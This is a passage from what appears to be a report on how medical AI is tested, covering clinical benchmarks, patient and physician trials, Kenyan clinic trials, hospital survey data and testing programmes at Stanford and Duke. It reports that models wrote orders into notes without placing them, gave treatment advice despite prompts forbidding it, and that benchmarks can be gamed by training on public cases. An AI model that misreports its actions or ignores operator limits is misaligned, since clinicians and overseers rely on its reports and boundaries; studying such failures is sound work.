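University researchers have built tests that developers don't control. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines 35 benchmarks covering five kinds of work, from writing clinical notes to administration. It is broader than a licensing exam, but it still scores written answers, and Stanford's own staff asked for many things it doesn't cover.

Bielick and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, in which only 5% used real patient data and 0.2% tested administrative tasks. They also describe stress tests in which leading models gave correct answers even after researchers had removed essential information from the question. These models may have learned the patterns of exam questions, which would be of little use with an unfamiliar chart.

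Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, tested models on work inside an electronic record system. They adapted 100 tasks from real requests for specialist advice at Stanford, and 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. A task typically required a model to search the patient's record, decide what to do, place orders and write a note, which took about 27 steps on average. A program checked the record for the orders, and a language model graded much of the reasoning and writing.

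The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a given attempt. When it tried each task three times, it succeeded at least once on about 57% of them and every time on only 28%. It therefore had mixed results on roughly 29% of the tasks, and a tester who ran each task once would have misjudged many of those.

Models left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning more often than they reached a plainly wrong conclusion, which was rare. Sometimes a model described the right order in its note but never placed it, an error that a test of the text alone would miss. Claude Opus 4.6 also contradicted some charts. In one case it stated that a patient wasn't taking a stomach-protecting drug, although the chart listed one, pantoprazole. The woman with the ulcer would probably go home on such a drug, so the same error in her instructions could be serious.

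These results are from spring 2026, and current models probably do better. OpenAI's score on HealthBench Professional has risen by 13 points since GPT-5.5, although nobody can convert that into a number of completed tasks. PhysicianBench doesn't yet include discharge summaries. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (June 2026) reached a similar judgement using PhysAssistBench, a harder mixture of vague requests from doctors, record searches and unclear answers from simulated patients. It called even the strongest models "far from reliable" as physicians' assistants.

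### Counting advice that could hurt someone

Task completion doesn't show how dangerous the failures are. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured that danger with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 meant that leaving it out could. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians had rated it as severe.

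A later update to the work added tests from 2026, covering 20 general and medical models and four clinical products that look up medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical products had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so following even the worst system's advice was safer.

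More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This figure may exaggerate the danger, because the automated marker was strict and often counted advice as missing when an answer implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor asking for a second opinion might not expect the model to cover. The strict standard suits discharge instructions better, since a patient at home has only the written instructions and can't be expected to fill in what they leave out.

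*IatroBench* (2026) had a similar result. It tested six models under a preregistered analysis plan, and all six had higher average scores for harm from omissions than for harm from bad advice. A Claude Opus model assigned these scores in a structured evaluation. A Claude Opus model also had the lowest omission score, which could partly reflect the evaluator's bias towards its own model family. For comparison, the paper also reports scores from its primary judge, Google's Gemini Flash.

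Physicians' ratings are slow and expensive, so developers of these tests increasingly want models to do the marking. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes a jury of several models. It also cites an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues, in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patients' questions. Those models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rates are out of date. Wu and colleagues compared their automated marker with three physicians on 1,410 judgements, and it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence for automated marking when physicians have already written a detailed list of right and wrong actions, but weaker evidence for having a model judge a discharge summary without such a list.

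The researchers also made 1,000 variants of the cases with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an irrelevant past illness. Every system did worse on these. This suggests that a result from one hospital may not hold at another, because the other hospital's notes will contain different irrelevant details.

For a small set of cases, people typed the questions into clinical products by hand. Wherever results from automated access were also available, the results from typing by hand were worse. The two kinds of testing took place up to two months apart, so an update might explain some of the gap. Still, a hospital should ask whether the vendor tested the product its staff will use on screen.

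Anyone can test a model on the published NOHARM cases, but a developer could also train on them. The researchers therefore keep some cases private. When they deliberately trained two models on the public cases, both got nearly perfect scores on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the comparison showed that pattern. The FDA shares this concern about public benchmarks, and a private set seems like a workable solution if an independent body manages it.

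### The model alone and the model with a person

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that an Oxford team ran with 1,298 members of the British public in late summer and autumn 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios. For each one, they had to choose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use, and collected 600 responses in each group.

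When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

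The models' advantage disappeared in two steps. They mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the full scenario, largely because people left out important symptoms. The rate then fell to under 35% when people decided which suggestions to accept. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third of those were correct, so people without medical training had to work out which ones were right. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

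The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. Licensing exam questions on the same conditions didn't. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it got fewer than 20% of their answers right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did much better than real people and did poorly on mostly different scenarios. Results from PhysAssistBench and other tests that rely on simulated patients should therefore be treated with caution.

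The three models are long out of date, and the participants weren't ill. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information, which would narrow the gap. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concluded from this and related research that patients shouldn't currently use public models for diagnosis or triage. The trial can't establish that for models released two years later. But it gives a vendor good reason to test with real patients before offering a version of the discharge tool that answers the woman's questions at home.

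Doctors also lose some of the benefit of AI. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The physicians did better when they had access to AI, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations the model had given them. If they had added all of the model's recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the plans they wrote or the model's own.

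The physicians at NYU Langone made the opposite mistake and left a model's errors in their summaries. Neither problem would appear in a test of the model alone. The physicians in the randomised study also worked on outpatient questions and had time to think, so the result may not hold for a resident discharging eight patients before noon.

### Two trials in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read each visit's record as the clinician wrote it. The tool showed green if it found no problem, yellow if it had advice the clinician could choose to open, and red if it found a safety concern the clinician had to acknowledge. The clinician made the final decision.

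*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic, and for the others it ran without showing them its output. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

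OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who did the rating. The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that reminds clinicians to write things down can make their care look better than it was. However, the raters also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which better note-taking alone wouldn't easily explain. The team also had GPT-4.1 rate visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings, so a vendor that relied on a model to rate visits would have reported a much larger benefit.

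The result also depended on work that no model developer could have done. Penda wrote Kenyan guidelines into the prompt and adjusted the threshold for red alerts. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, which testing before launch had missed. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as those who couldn't see them. Managers then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the benefit grew. A hospital that only switched on the same tool might never improve on the first month's results.

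The second trial measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results and was published in June 2026. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and didn't add incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

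After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the balance between the two groups varied widely across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. A large benefit or harm to patients is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit remains possible.

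Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news item from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre whose members worked on the trial, reports that finding in its title. Patients in the AI group did no better, however, so a vendor promoting the tool and a hospital sceptical of it could both cite the trial accurately.

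The first study's figures, which help to reconcile the two results, imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 55% of visits without the tool. If treatment fails for only about 2% of patients, most of those errors can't have led to failure within two weeks. Preventing some of them may still be worthwhile, but the effect on patients would be hard to detect. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions.

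Harmful advice can also be too rare for a small check to find. Before either study, Penda's staff had reviewed 100 uses of an earlier version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 with enough information to judge. In the later trial, experts rated 1.1% of 1,000 red alerts as unsafe and another 3.1% as somewhat unsafe. The two reviews covered different versions and kinds of output, so the true rates may have differed. But if 1.1% of the earlier outputs had been unsafe, a review of 99 would have found none about a third of the time.

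Both trials took place in one well-organised network of city clinics that had spent years on electronic records and quality checks. The trials are good evidence that a general model can help clinicians in that setting. An American hospital couldn't assume the same benefit, because its physicians have more training, its patients are sicker, and its tool will have a different prompt. Agweyu and colleagues also say their result is specific to the model version they used, which was a year old when they published.

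### Asking a model to stay outside device law

A vendor may try to keep its product outside US device law by writing the conditions for clinical decision support into the model's prompt. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's guidance. The models still readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a device, across a range of scenarios.

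The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The FDA has also relaxed its policy on single recommendations since then, so some of the answers that counted against the models might not concern the agency today, though advice in an emergency would. The experiment doesn't show that the vendor of a chart summariser is breaking the law, because that depends mainly on what the vendor intends.

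It does show that an instruction in a prompt is weak evidence that a product will stay within its intended use. Suppose the vendor tells its summariser never to recommend treatment, and the hospital then adds "flag anything urgent". The draft for the woman with the ulcer might then advise a transfusion. The vendor could test for this by running charts with obvious emergencies through the product with the hospital's prompt included. It could also add a separate filter that blocks treatment advice, and test that too.

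### Who could run these tests, and how far the results travel

The designs differ a good deal in who has the access to run them and in how soon the results go out of date.

| Design | Who could run it | Would the result hold at another hospital? | With another prompt? | With another model version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions, such as HealthBench | Anyone with access to the model | The score would, but it says little about any one hospital | Only roughly | No, but rerunning it is easy |
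| Tasks in a copy of a record system | Developer, vendor, outside laboratory or large hospital | Partly, since record-keeping differs | No | No, but rerunning it is fairly easy |
| Counting harmful advice | The same parties, if physicians have already rated the actions | Partly, for similar patients and questions | No | No, but the ratings can be reused |
| Trial with members of the public | Developer, vendor or university | Probably, for similar people and the same screen | Uncertain | The scores wouldn't, though the problems in communication might |
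| Trial in live clinics | A hospital or clinic network, usually with the vendor's help | Weakly | No | Uncertain, and repeating it takes months |
| Attempts to get device-like advice | Vendor, hospital or outside laboratory | Yes, if the whole product is the same | No | No, but rerunning it is easy |

An ordinary hospital could manage the last of these, and perhaps a small version of the first. It would struggle to run the others even once, let alone after every update. The vendor is better placed to rerun the automated tests each time it changes the model, and to include its own software and a sample of its customers' prompts in them. It could save trials with clinicians or patients for changes to what people see or what they use the tool for, and for any new model whose errors look different from the old one's.

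## Surveys of how many hospitals test their AI

Few hospitals could run most of those experiments, but most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they have checked it on their own data. The main national figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology. The association sends the survey to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems, usually the chief information officer, fills it in.

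### Where the 61% and 44% come from

The association first asked about AI in 2023. Its questions covered predictive models, which produce a risk score or classification, as the Epic sepsis model does, but not general models that write text. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes the best-known analysis of the answers, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

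These percentages are easy to misread. Bielick and colleagues, for example, treat all 2,425 hospitals as users of predictive models, but only about 1,700 were. As shares of all 2,425 hospitals, the 61% and 44% would be about 40% and 29%.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, gives the wording of the question. It asked hospitals what share of their predictive models they had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", and the choices were all, most, some, few, none and don't know. ONC counts the hospitals that answered "all" or "most" and gets 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, so Nong's team almost certainly counted the same way. Another 17% had tested some or a few of their models for accuracy. The same answers therefore support both the claim that 80% of hospitals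 that use predictive AI test it and the claim that nearly 40% don't test most of it.

In 2024 the figures rose to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, and 58% of users monitored most or all of their models after launch. For accuracy, 82% had tested at least a few models and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that answered "none".

The association also asked who was accountable for evaluating these models. Only 3% of hospitals said nobody was, and 74% named more than one person or committee. Yet at about one in seven hospitals, the person best placed to answer the survey didn't know whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy.

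*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same two surveys and found that the share of hospitals unsure who had made their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. Part of the increase may come from changes in the form or in who answered it, since hospitals are unlikely to have forgotten this so quickly. Still, a hospital that doesn't know which company made a model can't ask that company for its test results.

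### Which hospitals reported testing

The table shows the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had evaluated most or all of their models, according to ONC.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
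| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Uses Epic's record system | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another record system | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

In 2023, a hospital's size made surprisingly little difference to whether it tested its AI. Belonging to a health system mattered much more, and the gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year.

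Some of that gap may come from the wording of the question. A 40-bed hospital in a large system can truthfully answer "all" if the system's main teaching hospital tested every model on its own patients 200 miles away. An independent hospital can't count another hospital's tests this way. The sepsis studies found that a good result at one hospital was weak evidence about another, so the teaching hospital's tests may reveal little about how well the models work for the 40-bed hospital's patients.

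The for-profit figures look odd too. Among these hospitals, 85% reported testing most of their models for accuracy and 85% reported testing most of them for bias. These figures probably match because a few large chains gave the same answers for every hospital they own. The share of for-profit hospitals with models they had developed themselves also fell from 83% to 43% in one year, probably because a chain changed its answer or didn't reply.

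Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* also reports that Nong's study found local evaluation was more common at hospitals with higher operating margins and at those that built their own models. The researchers attributed the higher rate among hospitals that built their own models to skill, because people who can build a model can usually test one. By contrast, 24% of users relied entirely on models from the company that supplied their record system. Nong told McDill that hospitals with fewer resources were buying models "off the shelf" that might have been designed for very different patients.

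Hospitals were also less likely to test models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models that predict risks for inpatients. Nong's team suspected that hospitals wrongly saw administrative tools as harmless. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) gives an example from the University of California, San Francisco, where clinicians examined a tool that predicted missed appointments. It used factors including ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked the slots of patients it predicted would not come. If both patients came, each got less of the clinician's time. The health system decided to offer likely no-shows flexible times, video visits and help with transport instead.

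### Which hospitals adopted generative AI first

The association added generative AI to its survey in 2024. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed answers from 2,174 hospitals. It found that 31.5% already used generative AI built into their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Use was highest at major teaching hospitals, at 54%, compared with 26% at non-teaching hospitals. It was 39% among hospitals that belonged to a system and 16% among independent hospitals.

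The choice of record system made one of the largest differences to adoption. Of the hospitals that used Epic, 49% had generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle's customers and 14% of Meditech's. After adjusting for size, ownership and other differences, the researchers still found that Epic's customers were much more likely than Oracle's to use or plan to use generative AI. They concluded that the record vendor and the money to buy tools may drive adoption more than a hospital's ability to test what it adopts.

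They also examined how adoption related to three ways of testing predictive models: checking accuracy, checking bias and monitoring after launch. The table groups hospitals that used predictive models by how many of the three they applied to most or all of their models.

| Kinds of testing | Share of these hospitals | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
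|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did one kind of testing were the quickest to adopt generative AI, while those that did all three kinds were often a year behind. Excluding hospitals with no plans to adopt it in the coming year, those that did all three were 12 percentage points less likely to have already adopted it than those that did one, after adjustment. Everson and colleagues suggest that hospitals used to thorough testing wanted more evidence before adopting it.

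Multiplying the table's columns shows that about 47% of the early adopters did all three kinds of testing, the same share as among all the hospitals in the table, and about 23% did none, compared with 33% overall. These figures don't suggest that early adopters were unusually careless. The 23% are worrying, though, because they had brought in a technology that is harder to test even though they didn't regularly test the easier kind.

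*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the newest national figures, from a survey of 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025. It found that 77% used generative AI. Use of generative AI tools built into the record system nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61%. The paper describes the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure counted only built-in tools.

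Most of the growth came from AI scribes, which 73% of hospitals used. But 34%, or nearly 1,500 hospitals nationwide, used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, as the hospital in the running example does. Two-thirds of those hospitals relied only on their record vendor for this AI.

The 2025 data also show that generative AI is reaching hospitals with little experience of testing. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. About 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, so they had no routine for testing predictive models that they could adapt. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 29% reported tools they had developed themselves. Richwine and colleagues think these are mostly commercial models that the hospitals modified, for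 example by writing prompts, and those need local testing too.

### What a hospital means by "evaluated"

Richwine and colleagues reported which hospitals use generative AI but not which ones test it. The American Hospital Association did ask hospitals, in its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated on their own data. It repeated the question in this year's form (American Hospital Association, 2026), which also covers AI agents that complete tasks by themselves.

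The answers will need careful reading because the form's only example of accuracy for a generative tool is "usefulness of generated text", and a useful draft can still be wrong about a blood thinner. Suppose three physicians at the community hospital try the discharge tool for a week, read 30 drafts for patients on blood thinners and like them. The chief information officer could then honestly report that the hospital had evaluated the tool for accuracy, although 30 drafts are too few to rule out a rare error.

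The question about predictive AI is more precise, since its examples are sensitivity and specificity, but almost any test still counts. The question doesn't specify how many patients the test must include, how recent it must be, or what the hospital should do with a bad result. A full validation study counts, and so might a glance at a vendor's dashboard that uses the hospital's data. Even a careful hospital could be misled, since the first Epic sepsis model scored well when testers counted every prediction up to discharge.

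The surveys also rely on hospitals' own answers, which nobody checks. A chief information officer has some reason to make the hospital look careful, but may also not know about a test that the pharmacy ran, so the answers can overstate or understate how much testing happens. A survey of 650 hospital leaders, cited in *The VIBE-HI framework*, found that only 29% enforced policies on keeping an inventory of their AI and recording where it came from. A hospital without a reliable list of its models can only guess what share it has tested.

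The response rates were 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Huang and colleagues found that the hospitals that didn't reply tended to be smaller, more rural and independent. Researchers correct for this by giving extra weight to similar hospitals that did reply. If small hospitals with time to fill in a long form also have more time to test their AI, the correction fails and the true testing rates are lower than the published ones.

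MedTech Dive noted that the 2023 study also didn't show how many of the models were medical devices. That matters because a hospital might reasonably do less of its own testing on a product the FDA has reviewed. All of these surveys are American, so their rates may not hold in Europe or Britain, where hospitals work under different rules.

### Lack of means or lack of a requirement

Nong's team suggested several reasons why a hospital might not test its AI: the cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires it. The association didn't ask hospitals why they hadn't tested, so these reasons are the researchers' own. The last three would lead a hospital to leave testing to its vendor even if it had the money and skill to do it.

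The differences between hospitals support the explanation that a lack of resources limits testing. Hospitals test more if they have better margins, belong to a health system or employ staff who build models. *63% of Health Systems Lack Advanced AI Strategy Frameworks* (Pennic, 2026) reports an industry survey which found that 93% of health systems were deploying AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found in interviews that even academic medical centres differed, depending partly on their resources. Some had well-defined arrangements for evaluating AI, while others relied on personal relationships.

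But a lack of resources can't fully explain the lack of testing. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in health systems used predictive AI, and 24% of those users didn't report testing most of it for accuracy, or about 21% of all system hospitals. Among independent hospitals, 37% used it and 59% of those users didn't report testing most of it, or about 22% of all independent hospitals. Because systems own more than two-thirds of hospitals, most of the hospitals in this position belonged to a system, and many of them could presumably have got help from colleagues elsewhere in it.

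Money alone also can't easily explain why hospitals test less for bias than for accuracy. In 2023, at least 19% of hospitals using AI models had tested most of them for accuracy but had not tested most of them for bias. A hospital that has already compared a model's scores with patients' outcomes can check whether the results differ between men and women with little extra work. Comparisons between smaller groups are harder because there may be too few patients. Many hospitals that could have made at least the simple comparisons apparently didn't think they had to.

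Hospitals that rely on vendors don't always test less, however. Nearly all of Epic's customers use predictive AI, mostly from Epic, and in 2024 they were far more likely than other vendors' customers to report having tested it. This may be because they tend to be larger and to belong to hospital systems, which the table doesn't adjust for. Some vendors may also make local testing easier, or supply reports that hospitals count as testing.

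The rise in bias testing may show the effect of a legal requirement. The federal government issued its rule on discrimination by decision tools in spring 2024, just as the survey was starting. Reported bias testing rose by 13 percentage points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, compared with 8 points for accuracy testing. The rule may have had nothing to do with this, since its duty on decision tools took effect only in May 2025 and a somewhat different set of hospitals replied each year. If hospitals were preparing for the rule, they were mostly members of hospital systems, where bias testing rose from 46% to 62%, compared with 30% to 31% at independent hospitals.

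That pattern fits a combination of the two explanations, in which a requirement prompts testing mainly at hospitals that already have the staff to do it. The survey answers from 2025 and 2026 would be a better test, because by then the duty applied to everyone. If independent hospitals are still near 31%, the requirement has probably done little without the money or help that the hospital association has asked for. If their rate has jumped, many of them could have tested all along, although some may have changed only their survey answers.

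## Hospitals that built their own testing programmes

A few hospitals have published detailed accounts of how they evaluated AI tools. The fullest come from Stanford and Duke, two academic health systems that built their own assistants for searching and summarising patients' charts. Both employ engineers and data scientists that most hospitals lack, so their experience shows roughly how much testing a hospital can do when it has the necessary skills.

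### Stanford's assessments and its record assistant

In 2023 Stanford Health Care set up a process for sorting proposed AI tools by risk and deciding which ones need a full assessment. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, explained in *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* (Becker's Hospital Review) that software that transcribes Zoom meetings doesn't need one. A group that includes senior executives makes the final decision on tools that need a full assessment.

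The full assessment is called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. According to *Standing on FURM ground* (2024), the data science team looks for ethical problems, projects the tool's finances, checks whether the IT department can run it, and plans its launch and monitoring. The team also simulates how useful the tool would be given the staff available to act on its output, because correctly flagging 40 patients a day is of limited use if the only nurse assigned to the tool can see ten.

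By early 2024 the team had assessed six tools, and two had moved on to planning and implementation. Stanford may have delayed the other four rather than rejected them, so two out of six isn't a pass rate. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* criticises FURM for reaching its decision without a specific test of the model's performance. The article proposes its own test, which creates an incentive to find a gap, but the criticism seems fair. Without a fixed standard, executives could approve one summariser and reject another with the same error rate.

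Stanford's executives had data on error rates when they considered ChatEHR, the hospital's record assistant. Its pilot had grown from 15 users in January 2025 to 150 by June. The team ran an automated fact check on 447 summaries from July and found an average of 2.49 claims per summary that the chart didn't support. Most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory results, who had done what, or the overall plan of care. Shah and colleagues took the pilot's results to the executives in August, and in September Stanford opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners.

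Stanford launched a tool knowing that its summaries contained two or three unsupported claims on average. That could be sensible if most of the errors were trivial and users checked the output, as the training video told them to. But the average counts a wrong date and a wrong drug equally, so it can't show whether the tool was safe enough.

Stanford also runs seven automations, each of which uses a general model for one fixed task. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions from a tool that flags patients who may need hospice care, and with 77.9% from one that flags surgical patients who may need a medical specialist. Stanford has no agreement figures for some of the others because it launched them before it was collecting feedback consistently.

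### Duke's oversight committee and Scout

Duke's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support committee oversees the health system's clinical algorithms. It was reviewing 52 models when Duke published its framework, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes one of the framework's four phases as silent evaluation, Duke's name for shadow deployment.

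Scout, Duke's health record assistant, answers questions about one patient at a time and links every claim to its source in the chart. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duke introduced it. In a randomised trial across seven specialties in late 2025, clinicians finished tasks in 37.6% less time with Scout, and their answers were no less accurate by the trial's standard. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found that it had made none of them up.

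A security review took the first months of 2026. Testers working in one patient's chart tried and failed to extract another patient's data, but they found ways to improve the access controls and logs. The oversight committee confirmed its approval in late April. On July 9, ten months after the trial began, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts. Account holders had to take a course of about 11 minutes before they could use it.

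Scout's users can type any request they like, so Duke can't test every use in advance. Instead, it asks for more evidence as more people share a saved prompt:

- If one person uses the prompt, that person checks each output, and Duke asks for nothing further.
- For up to about five users, the prompt must succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patients.
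- For about six to 20 users, the local team must evaluate at least 30 runs, add safety to the list and send the results to Scout's central team.
- For everyone, the prompt needs formal approval and continuing automated checks.

By August 2026, staff had saved 752 prompts, two of which were approved for use across the whole health system. Staff had probably never sought that approval for most of the others. Saved prompts accounted for only 19% of the 80,465 tasks that people had given Scout. The rest were outside the system for saving and approving prompts, and the main check on each answer was the clinician who had asked for it.

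The early thresholds are low. A prompt that goes wrong for one patient in ten still has a 59% chance of getting five patients right in a row (0.9⁵). It is reasonable to ask for little evidence when five people use a prompt, since few patients are exposed, but less reasonable if the prompt concerns blood thinners. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

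Even so, the testing found a dangerous fault in April 2026, when clinicians evaluating a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians document doses could spot the mistake. No incorrect summary had reached a patient's chart. The team told the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate a dose, and later added the same rule to the instructions that govern all of Scout's answers.

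In May the team found that Scout could in principle answer without evidence if a chart search failed partway through. The team moved the evidence check to just before Scout answers and added two automatic tests that run before every release. Duke could make both repairs because it built the product. A hospital that had bought Scout could have added the dose rule to its own prompt, but it would have needed the vendor to move the evidence check.

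Yeh and colleagues work for the institute that built Scout, and they could not assemble a complete record of incidents, so there may have been more than these two faults.

### UC San Diego and Mass General Brigham

UC San Diego Health has gone further than most in measuring what happens to patients. *Supporting Health AI for Impact*, a presentation to the FDA by Longhurst, the health system's chief clinical and innovation officer, reports that deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 17% after the system introduced COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis. The presentation gives a 95% range of 0.3% to 3.5%, presumably in percentage points of mortality, so the true benefit could be very small. Something else that changed at the same time may also explain part of the fall. A tool that writes discharge summaries would be harder to judge by patient outcomes, because events such as a repeat bleed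 are rare.

UC San Diego also tested how doctors used an AI tool that read chest X-rays in its emergency department early in the pandemic. It asked physicians about 202 of the 1,855 images the tool had analysed. They said the tool was easy to use in 86% of cases and had affected their decisions in 20%. A hospital could copy this survey cheaply, although it doesn't show whether the decisions improved.

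Longhurst wants Medicare's administrators to require hospitals to test and monitor AI locally, and the FDA to have more power over products already on sale. Hospital executives rarely ask for more regulation of hospitals. But UC San Diego could probably meet such a requirement already, while a small hospital would find it much harder.

At Mass General Brigham in Boston, a team tested a tool meant to help genetic counsellors find research on DNA variants. Sandy Aronson, a technology executive there, told KFF Health News (*Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*) that the team asked the tool the same question several times in a short period and got different results. Any hospital could run this test in an afternoon. It can expose an unreliable tool, but consistent answers may still be wrong.

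### Smaller hospitals

The people who ran these programmes also wrote most of the accounts of them. A hospital whose programme collapsed, or that never had the staff to start one, has little to publish. The published cases therefore show what testing can achieve at a successful academic centre but provide little evidence about ordinary hospitals. KFF Health News reported that Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told an agency panel he didn't believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical setting. The programmes at Stanford and Duke suggest he was too pessimistic, but he may have been right about most hospitals.

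Joyce and colleagues describe a simpler process at Bryan Health, a Nebraska system that isn't an academic centre. A working group first decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review. If it does, five teams each complete a 12-question assessment, covering clinical matters, security, law, quality and data. The working group then combines the answers into a risk profile for the people installing the tool. Bryan was still deciding how to monitor tools after launch.

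Many community hospitals could probably work through sixty questions. Doing so could reveal that nobody at the hospital is responsible for the tool or that the vendor has no plan for updates. It wouldn't have revealed the dosing error at Duke, which clinicians found by reading summaries.

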